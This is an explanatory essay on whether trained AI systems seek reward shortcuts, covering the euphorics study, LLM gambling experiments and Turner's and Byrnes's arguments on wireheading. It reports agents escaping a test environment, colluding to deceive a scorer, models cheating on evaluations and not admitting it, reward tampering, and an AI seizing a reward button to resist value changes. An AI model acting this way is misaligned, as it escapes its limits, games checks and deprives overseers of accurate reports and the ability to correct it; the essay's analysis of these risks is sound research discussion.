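Agents like these can often foresee what a shortcut will do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them, which should have been working in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Planning a deception together is hard without some idea of what it will achieve, so these agents can't be excused for lack of foresight, as Metoyer's agents can.

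There is a little evidence about how models judge their own cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, models often failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and when a user challenged them, they said it was wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no less prone to cheating, and the researchers suspect that training methods matter more than ability. If better reasoning were enough to deter cheating, we would expect more capable models to cheat less. The models' answers when challenged are harder to interpret, because a model that admits wrongdoing only after a user objects may just be agreeing with the user.

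## Language models offered inputs optimised to please them

In 2026 Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made inputs that a given model would prefer to almost anything else, and called them euphorics. Offering a model euphorics is more like offering it a drug than cheating on a test is, because cheating gives a model a higher score at most. Their study, *AI Wellbeing*, also measured the more ordinary likes and dislikes of 56 language models.

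### Turning forced choices into utilities

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's review of the evidence, describes how the researchers showed a model records of two conversations, laid out as though it had taken part in both. One might be about dull clerical work and the other about a creative project. The researchers then asked the model which experience had made it "more happy / less sad", and it could answer only A or B.

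From many such choices they worked out a utility for each conversation. Each utility has an average, μ, and a spread, σ, because a model doesn't always choose the same way. The chance that it picks A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. If A's average is one point higher than B's and both spreads are 1, the model should pick A about 76% of the time. With a gap of two points, it should pick A about 92% of the time.

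The models' choices were coherent enough for this formula to predict them fairly well, and larger models were more coherent. The researchers also estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, conversations in which users shared good news about themselves averaged +2.30 and coding averaged +0.70. Conversations with a user in crisis averaged −1.34. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, scored lowest, at −1.63.

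Other measures agreed with the utilities to some extent. Models rated from 1 to 7 how happy a conversation had made them. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these ratings and the forced choices was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models with a tool for ending conversations tended to use it more in those with low utility, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others.

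### Static that outranks a cure for cancer

The researchers used reinforcement learning to produce short passages called text euphorics, rewarding text that a model chose in hypothetical comparisons. One describes sunlight through leaves, children laughing, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In some contrived comparisons, models chose a text euphoric over saving a human life.

To make a euphoric image, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the model's preference for the image. People see only coloured static, while models describe kittens, baby pandas, a smiling woman with a laughing baby, or a Buddha in a garden. The same method run in reverse produces images that models rank near the bottom, and the Center discourages further research on those in case models can suffer.

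*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an online guide to the paper, reports a ranking of 30 images together with 644 written descriptions. Euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends". This is less alarming than it sounds, because the model was comparing an image it was shown with a sentence, and the choice was hypothetical, like those about the experience machine.

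The rise in other measures is more informative, because only forced choices had guided the optimisation. Models' ratings of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their answers to open-ended questions became more cheerful. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so the images had not simply confused them.

A euphoric image made for one model had little or no effect on others, so it seems to exploit something peculiar to that model. Heroin, by contrast, affects nearly everyone who takes it, and Baerends's big eggs appealed to a whole colony of gulls.

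### Four doors

Another test is closer to the experiments with rats. It gave a model four options, which Williams describes as doors, and no information about what lay behind them. Each door led to a different set of images:

- euphoric images
- ordinary images that the model liked
- ordinary images that the model disliked
- images optimised to be disliked

For the first four rounds, the researchers made the model sample the doors to see what each one delivered. After that it chose freely and saw an image from the door it picked. A model choosing at random would open the euphoric door 25% of the time. Across 100 rounds, according to the online guide, Qwen 2.5 VL 32B opened it 61% of the time, compared with 82% for the larger Qwen 2.5 VL 72B and 78% for the newer Qwen 3 VL 32B. All three are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so other companies' models may behave differently.

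These models learned where the euphoric images were and mostly returned to them. But we would expect the same of any agent with a stable preference and a memory of what it has seen. Without the euphoric door, the models might have chosen the pleasant ordinary images just as consistently, and few people would call that addiction.

The models also neglected nothing by returning to the euphoric images, because every door led to an image. Researchers who study cocaine in rats learned much more when they added a lever for sweet water. A similar experiment with models would add a door that led to a useful task, or to one of the conversations that models rate highly.

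### Comparing the models with human addicts

Gioino (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* that the models showed "human-like levels of addiction". The Center for AI Safety itself uses the term "addiction-like behavior". *Deconstruct* (2026), a commentary generated by a language model, quotes the paper as setting two conditions for a functional counterpart of addiction: the model must strongly prefer euphorics to all the alternatives, and exposure must increase its desire for more.

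The door test gives some support for the first condition but little evidence about the second, because a model that opens the euphoric door more often over the rounds may only be learning which door it is. Human addiction also has other signs, and we can ask what each would look like in a model.

| Sign in people | Counterpart in a model | Evidence from the euphorics study |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | The same image gradually loses its effect, and only a stronger one restores it. | The door test did not measure it. |
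| Withdrawal | When the images stop, the model's mood ratings or its work become worse than before it saw any. | The door test never took the images away. |
| Paying a rising cost | The model keeps choosing euphorics as they cost it more and more. | Every door cost the same, a single choice. |
| Use despite disapproval | The model says it would rather not see the images but keeps choosing them. | The door test did not ask for the model's opinion. |

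A psychiatrist would need three signs of dependence to diagnose a person, and the door test doesn't clearly establish any. Tolerance and withdrawal may not be possible in the usual sense, because they come from changes in the body that outlast the dose, and choosing doors doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers set in training. Any effect of the images can last only through the record of the conversation. A new conversation starts without that record, so the model keeps no trace of the images, unlike a soldier addicted in Vietnam, who was still a former addict when he got home.

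The easiest sign to test would be how much a model will give up to get euphorics. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which models first moved freely around a virtual environment and chose between alternatives, and the researchers then added costs and rewards. Researchers could put euphorics behind one door and make it steadily harder to open until the model gave up, as Cantin's rats did. The euphorics study came closest to this when it offered the images as a reward for answering requests that models normally refuse. The offer usually raised compliance by less than 5 percentage points.

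### Models at a slot machine

A gambling experiment gives better evidence about loss of control. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models $100 of pretend money and a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. On average, a player gets back 90 cents for each dollar bet (0.3 × 3 = 0.9), so the best plan is to stop immediately.

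The models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games when every bet was fixed at $10, and in 5% to 72% when they could bet anything from $5 to $100. They also chased their losses. After one loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58% on average. Some of that increase is automatic, since the same bet is a larger share of a smaller balance, but with fixed bets the increase was only 10%.

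Larger bets did not fully explain the bankruptcies. A further test compared games with a fixed bet to games where the model could bet any amount up to that figure. Across three models, the games with free choice still ended in bankruptcy more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues then gave one small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a little more freedom at a time.

| Rule for the bet | Games ending in bankruptcy |
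|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% |
| The model picks a bet of up to $70 once and keeps to it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

So the model did little harm when it had to keep to its first choice, and ruined itself when it could choose again after a loss. The restriction looks a lot like precommitment, except that the researchers imposed it. The effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. Someone who has lost $70 out of $100 can't afford to bet $70 again. Also, when Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison, the model bet in only 56 of its 100 fixed-bet games.

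In a related investment game, asking models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. In nearly half of the games where they set goals, the models raised their target while playing. A goal offers little protection if the player can change it at any time. By contrast, telling models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting wherever there was one.

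Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for a pattern of choices, and make no claim about craving or withdrawal. Most of the models were small or cheap and are now well behind the best, so these figures may be a poor guide to current systems. The improvement after a one-line instruction suggests that bad reasoning caused some of the losses. That would make these models unlike Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who reasons well and takes the drug anyway.

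### Whether the models are seeking pleasure

Ren and colleagues say they measured "functional" pleasure and pain, meaning internal states that do the same job as pleasure and pain, whether or not the model feels anything. They take no position on whether models are conscious. Williams accepts that language models have internal states that vary with how good or bad a situation seems, but doubts that anyone has shown that these states work like pleasure.

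One problem is that asking which experience made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may prompt it to play a character who can. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, similarly told Gioino in an interview that the model may be expressing feelings or may be representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

The tool for ending conversations avoids that question, but models may use it without feeling anything like displeasure. Training teaches them which topics are inappropriate, so a model might end a conversation and later call it unhappy only because it judged the conversation inappropriate.

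Williams also points out that a utility function can summarise choices without causing them. Ren and colleagues found that they could predict a model's choices from its internal activity almost as well as from its other choices (82.9% against 84.6%), but they did not alter that activity to see whether the choices changed. In a separate study that Williams reviews, Oscar Gilg and colleagues altered one model's internal activity and made it choose tasks it would otherwise have turned down, but the same method had no effect on a larger model. Even where the method works, the internal state could be closer to a judgement than to a pleasure, just as a calm chess player keeps track of who is winning without necessarily enjoying it.

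Williams argues that euphorics should not be called drugs, because there is only an image behind the door, whereas a drug or an electrode changes the brain's state directly. On this view, a euphoric is a supernormal stimulus, like the blue egg that Tinbergen's songbirds kept sliding off, and choosing it is not wireheading.

Williams proposes a "painkiller test" that would come closer to wireheading. A model gets three buttons and has to discover what they do. One raises an internal signal that researchers suspect works like pleasure, another lowers it, and the third does nothing. If the suspicion is right, the model should return to the button that raises the signal, especially when it starts from a bad state.

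Berg and Kaiser (2026) came close to this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They built a signal from each model's average internal activity while it read positive and negative passages, then injected it partway through the model's processing. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' later choices shifted in proportion to the dose. The signal did not arrive as an image or text that the model could misread, so it is much more like an electrode than a euphoric is.

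### A preference, or a fooled measurement

Critics of the euphorics study could argue more simply that the images may raise the preference score without reflecting the model's preferences, as a photograph of 1,000 cups raises the cup robot's count. For more than a decade, researchers have fooled image-recognition programs with adversarial inputs, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice. Ren and colleagues made euphorics in much the same way, but they targeted a preference score instead of a label.

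The rise in the other measures counts against this. Jhaveri and colleagues propose two tests before we attribute a state like pleasure to a model: several measures of the state should agree, and it should predict what the model does in other settings. Euphorics do well on the first test, but all the measures came from the same model looking at the same image. If the model mistook static for kittens and rainbows, we would expect it to rate the image highly, write cheerfully and choose it again. Misperception is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because in at least one model the euphoric images scored higher than the best natural ones.

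The two explanations could also both be true. Baerends's giant eggs fooled the gulls that retrieved them, but the gulls still wanted the eggs. Euphorics may likewise exploit a flaw in how a model compares images and still direct its behaviour. To find out how strongly they do, we would have to test whether a model gives up something it otherwise works for in order to see them. More ratings of the same image would not show this, even if they agreed.

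### Nobody has asked an informed model to decline

The models in the door test had access to euphorics that worked, but learned about them only by looking at them. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a study in which a model was told that an input was optimised to raise its preference for that input, asked to consider whether it wanted more, and then allowed to choose.

The experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could explain the euphorics to a model before it had seen any and ask whether it would rather have them or do a useful task. They could then put the task behind one of the other doors and count how often the model opened each. Asking again after fifty rounds would test whether exposure changes the model's judgement, as a trial of the experience machine would for people. The model's choices should carry more weight than its answers, because companies train their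 models to sound responsible. A model that said it would rather do the task but kept opening the euphoric door would be much like the unwilling addict.

A model might also decline because training has taught it to turn down anything that sounds like a drug. To check for this, the researchers could attach the same warning to a door with ordinary photographs behind it. If the model avoided that door just as often, it would be reacting to the warning, and we would learn little about euphorics from its refusal.

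## Whether human resistance is evidence about trained AI

Nobody has yet asked a well-informed model to decline a euphoric, but people decline drugs they understand all the time. Some AI researchers therefore look to people for evidence about what a mind shaped by reward will want. The argument is roughly this:

1. People acquire many of their desires through reward, because the brain strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to something good.
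2. Many people understand that a drug or an electrode could give them more reward than ordinary life does.
3. Most of them don't seek it out, and they go on caring about their families, friends and work.
4. Engineers train AI systems by a process that resembles human learning in the ways that matter here.
5. So a trained AI may also come to care about things in the world more than about its reward.

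The first two premises are probably true, although people surely acquire some desires in other ways. The third is well supported for cocaine and heroin. It is less certain for pleasures that require giving up little, since about half of Hindriks and Douven's participants accepted their pill. Most of the dispute is about the fourth.

### How reward can create desires for other things

The AI researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case for the conclusion in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He describes someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends". Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward, so the person mainly comes to want pizza and company more. Someone who spent the meal thinking about how rewarding it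 was would gradually come to care more about reward itself. Turner thinks some people do care about reward itself, and he expects capable AI systems to care about it to some extent, but less than about other things.

Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was just running, which were presumably about trash. Once the robot works out what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves trash lying around. So it doesn't press the button, for the same reason that the outcome maximiser leaves its reward signal alone. Turner believes this is why people usually don't wirehead. They have come to care about things like dogs, and they can see that wireheading would turn them into people who no longer care about those things.

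Training favours the agents that collect the most reward, so one might expect it to favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that it favours everything that goes along with reward just as strongly. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also favours robots that like red objects. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but few people try to leave as many as possible. This is a good reply as long as doing the task earns the most reward. But if the robot can get more reward by tampering, training will favour tampering as soon as the robot tries it.

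Turner developed these ideas in conversation with Quintin Pope, a leading proponent of shard theory. Filan (2023) interviewed Pope about the theory, which compares AI training to how a person learns within one lifetime. It suggests that a trained mind may contain many desires that different situations activate, with no single goal behind them. On this view, a desire for reward would have to compete with the others.

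Turner concedes in a footnote that he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, so most people may be close to reward optimizers about pizza, though they would probably choose differently about their children. The comparison is loose because Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals, but it suggests that people resist shortcuts only for some of the things they want.

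### Why a shortcut never taken is never reinforced

Turner's argument mainly concerns methods like PPO, which Metoyer used. In the simplest method of this family, the agent keeps a number for each action, and a higher number makes the action more likely. After one round of training, the number for action a changes on average by

α π(a) (r(a) − r̄)

where α sets the speed of learning, π(a) is the chance that the agent takes the action, r(a) is the reward the action brings, and r̄ is the average reward the agent currently gets. If the agent never takes the action, π(a) is zero and so is the change, however large the reward would have been.

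Suppose the cup robot gets a reward of 10 for an afternoon without tampering and would get 1,000 by tampering, but it tries tampering on only one afternoon in a million. The average push toward tampering is about 0.001α per afternoon, but on an afternoon when the robot does try it, the push is about 990α.

Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs generally assume that the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out that if people learned like this, they would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. People don't explore that thoroughly, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself.

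But training gives an AI far more opportunities than a person has, and small chances add up, as smokers' yearly risk of dependence does. If the chance of tampering is one in a million each afternoon, a robot that worked every afternoon for fifty years would have less than a 2% chance of ever tampering, while one that went through three million simulated afternoons would have a 95% chance.

So it matters how often AI systems stumble on tampering. In a follow-up essay, Turner cites an experiment in which Denison and colleagues tried to nudge a model step by step toward changing its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He takes this as support for his view, since the model hardly ever tampered even though the reward function was clearly broken. The rate is low, but one trial in about 4,000 is often enough for training to find the shortcut. If the model had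 been learning from those trials, it would have had eight chances to learn that tampering increases its reward.

Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should "keep cocaine out of the crib". This is sensible, but it means an AI's early safety depends on its developers, and its own reflection could protect it only later.

### After the first try

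Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn as brains do, gives a reason why the first try could be decisive. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines an agent that plans by its current desires rather than to maximise reward, and a simple-minded "demon" that keeps editing those desires to match the reward. The demon can't tell why a reward arrived, so it credits whatever the agent was thinking about.

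Byrnes expects these desires to settle mostly on things in the world. Credit tends to go to whatever came slightly before the reward, and candy comes before the brain signal it causes. The demon also acts only on surprises. Suppose a child has learned that candy brings 10 units of reward, and later reads that candy works by setting off signals in her brain. The next piece of candy brings a surprise of

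10 − 10 = 0

so the demon has no credit to give to the idea of brain signals, and she goes on wanting candy. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers".

It protects her only from shortcuts she hasn't tried. If stimulating her brain directly brought 1,000 units, the first time would produce a surprise of about 990, and much of the credit would go to the electrode. *AGI and Wireheading*, a forum post, describes the same sequence in people. The idea of wireheading tempts them only weakly until they try it once, after which their brains keep bringing it to mind. According to the post, a "baby" AI with easy access to its reward channel would wirehead immediately and end up doing nothing else.

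Designers need an agent's desires to move toward its reward, because otherwise the agent would learn nothing from the reward. But if its desires matched the reward perfectly, the agent would want to tamper with the reward.

Byrnes also distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward if nothing else changes, from a strong one, which is caring only about reward. He thinks almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one. But a weak drive can be enough to make a machine wirehead. The cup robot cared only slightly about its signal, yet it spent its afternoon tampering because the false signal was so large.

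Human drug use fits the account only in part. Most people who try cocaine never become dependent on it, so a single large reward often doesn't come to control their behavior. This may be because cocaine wears off and people return to the rest of their lives, but a false reward signal in a computer doesn't have to wear off.

### Whether people are a fair comparison

People may be the wrong kind of reward learner for Turner's argument, which is about methods that strengthen past behaviour. People also plan, and some planning systems aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the goal for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner agrees that AIXI, the ideal agent that Ring and Orseau studied, would seek reward, but he doubts that any system people train will come to resemble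 it.

The existence of people who don't want reward above all else is enough to refute the claim that learning from reward always produces a mind that does. It is much weaker evidence about how often such learning produces one, because human brains share one basic design, which makes eight billion people closer to a single example than to eight billion independent ones.

Evolution may also explain much of people's reluctance. It prepared us to love our children, and that love competes with the appeal of an electrode, even though our ancestors never encountered one. Culture adds years of warnings before anyone offers a child a drug. One reply is that evolution itself works partly through reward. For example, it made cliff edges frightening, and each person then learns to stay away from them. Developers could in principle choose rewards that produce similar attachments in an AI. But nobody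 knows which rewards would do that, so the reply shows at most that it may be possible.

Language models do absorb human culture, because they are trained on human writing before reward training begins. This led Turner to withdraw part of his case. In 2022 he argued that an agent would form its values before it had a concept of reward, much as children care about their friends long before they hear of dopamine. In the follow-up, he acknowledges that language models have already learned about reward from text, so reward training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. That text also describes clever AIs as chasing reward, and the models may come to imitate them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

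Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce wireheading spontaneously. He has said he would be proved wrong by a published result in which a system chose more reward over finishing its task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, by interfering with the reward signal itself. The result would count only if nobody had told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

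He separates this from finding an unintended way to do a task, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program. By his standard, most of the cheating that Gray Swan recorded doesn't count against his claim, and neither does the finding that late-stage versions of o3 acted on beliefs about their graders. That standard is a fair test of his claim, but a model could fall well short of it and still care a good deal about what graders reward.

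### Where people and trained AI differ most

| Difference | People | Trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control over exposure | Most can stay away from heroin, and many never see any. | Developers decide what it meets in training, where it may try a shortcut many times. |
| Ability to edit itself | Appetite drugs and electrodes change a few desires, crudely. | With access to its own code or weights, it might remove a desire or add one. |
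| Quality of the satisfier | Drugs wear off, harm the body and often lose their effect. | A false reward signal could stay at its maximum without harming the system. |
| Competing goals | Hunger, children, friends and work all pull against a drug. | It may have many goals or very few, depending on its training. |
| Outside pressure | Families, employers and the police respond to drug use. | Developers can monitor it, retrain it or switch it off. |

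The comparison between people and trained AI is probably weakest where they differ in how often they have tried a shortcut and how good it was. Much of the evidence that people resist comes from those who never tried a drug, or who tried one that was expensive, unpleasant or short-lived. Perhaps the only close human counterpart to an AI that had tried a perfect and permanent shortcut thousands of times is Portenoy's patient, who controlled her own brain stimulator.

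Outside pressure is harder to judge. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that the social norms and institutions that constrain people don't constrain AI systems. An AI may also have nobody whose disapproval matters to it the way their families' disapproval mattered to the Vietnam veterans. Developers have stronger tools than any family, since they can rewrite the system, but that gives the system a reason to resist them. Turner quotes Pope's remark that an AI might want control of the reward button just to stop anyone from using it to change its values, so an AI could seize the button even if it had no interest in reward.

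### Sweeteners, contraception and ice cream

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a much darker lesson from human drives in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI training with evolution rather than with a single lifetime. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they point out that people who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for energy itself. Once people could make what they liked, they made sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* makes a similar point about contraception, which agents who cared only about spreading their genes would never use.

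Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them grew large when technology improved. An AI trained to win people's approval might likewise find, once it had the power, that drugging people into expressing happiness satisfied its drives best.

In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope disputes the comparison. Evolution built the brain's reward system, but individual people learned to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. In his view, the example shows only that a system does more of what it has been rewarded for, and developers can avoid the problem by not rewarding things they don't want. This answers the ice cream example well, but it assumes that developers can tell what they are rewarding. A person who grades an AI's answers may reward flattery without noticing.

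Other critics question how much the examples prove. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream or sucralose, but a reader of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) replied in January 2026 that these tastes were predictable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on parables and analogies where it should give evidence. They have a stake in this, since critics say their work will destroy the world, but the complaint is reasonable because we can't infer how likely a bad outcome is for AI from one species' taste for sweeteners.

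Turner's view of wireheading is close to that of Yudkowsky and Soares. All three expect a trained system to want something that used to go along with reward, but they disagree about how near that will be to what the developers intended. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that AI systems will pass through a stage with many shallow drives, a little like a squirrel's, and end up with messy goals that differ from the intended ones.

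Work in simpler settings gives that worry some support. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy construct a simple example in which a reward function that even slightly rewards the means to a goal as though they were the goal leads to severe misalignment. Caring about a means for its own sake can keep an agent from wireheading, as it does for someone who has come to love her work and not just the pay, but it can also leave an AI severely misaligned.

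Contraception is an easy way to satisfy sexual desire without reproducing, and most people who reflect on it approve, because they care about their partners and the children they plan to have rather than how many copies of their genes exist. An AI that reflected as carefully would presumably protect what it had come to value, whether or not its developers had intended those values.

### How much of what people value would survive

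An AI can refuse to wirehead in order to protect a goal that people would hate. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The AI turns down a change that would make it happy because the change would lead to fewer cubes, just as people should turn down a pill that would make them love titanium cubes. The AI's refusal is as well reasoned as theirs, but it would leave people no better off.

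The prospects would be better if an AI had some drives like ours and, through them, cared about the same things we do. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake might keep exploring after it had learned everything useful, and would have a reason to refuse any change that made it stop. But a curiosity drive can be satisfied by something trivial, as it was in Burda's agents when they had a television with unpredictable pictures. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might well replace its curiosity with a calculation of how useful new information is likely to be. The AI would then investigate at least as much, but without enjoying it.

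Reflection wouldn't give an AI a love of variety either. If Anyone Builds It describes a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then use the rest to make the best one and eat the same cheesecake until the end of time. It knows that a human would be bored, but doesn't care. The cheesecakes are real, so this isn't wireheading, and the AI makes no mistake by its own standards.

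An AI could also share a human value but give it too little weight. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares notes that people regularly trade off spreading their genes against other things they want. He argues that if an AI's goals included goodness only in that way, the future would not be particularly good. A small weight might still preserve something of value if meeting people's needs took few of the AI's resources, but the AI would give that up whenever it conflicted with a goal to which it gave more weight.

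The economist Robin Hanson objects in his review that the argument would condemn almost any large change, including changes in our own descendants. They too will grow up in conditions that human genes were not selected for, and they may want things we would find strange or empty. He has a point, although our descendants will at least start with human brains and human parents. That advantage will shrink if they learn to edit their desires as freely as an AI might.

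Knowing that an AI has a drive with a familiar name isn't enough to predict that it would resist wireheading as a human would. A mother who loves her children would not accept convincing imitations of them, even if she could arrange to forget the exchange, but an AI that enjoyed human company might accept imitations of people if they were cheaper to run, without thinking anything was missing.
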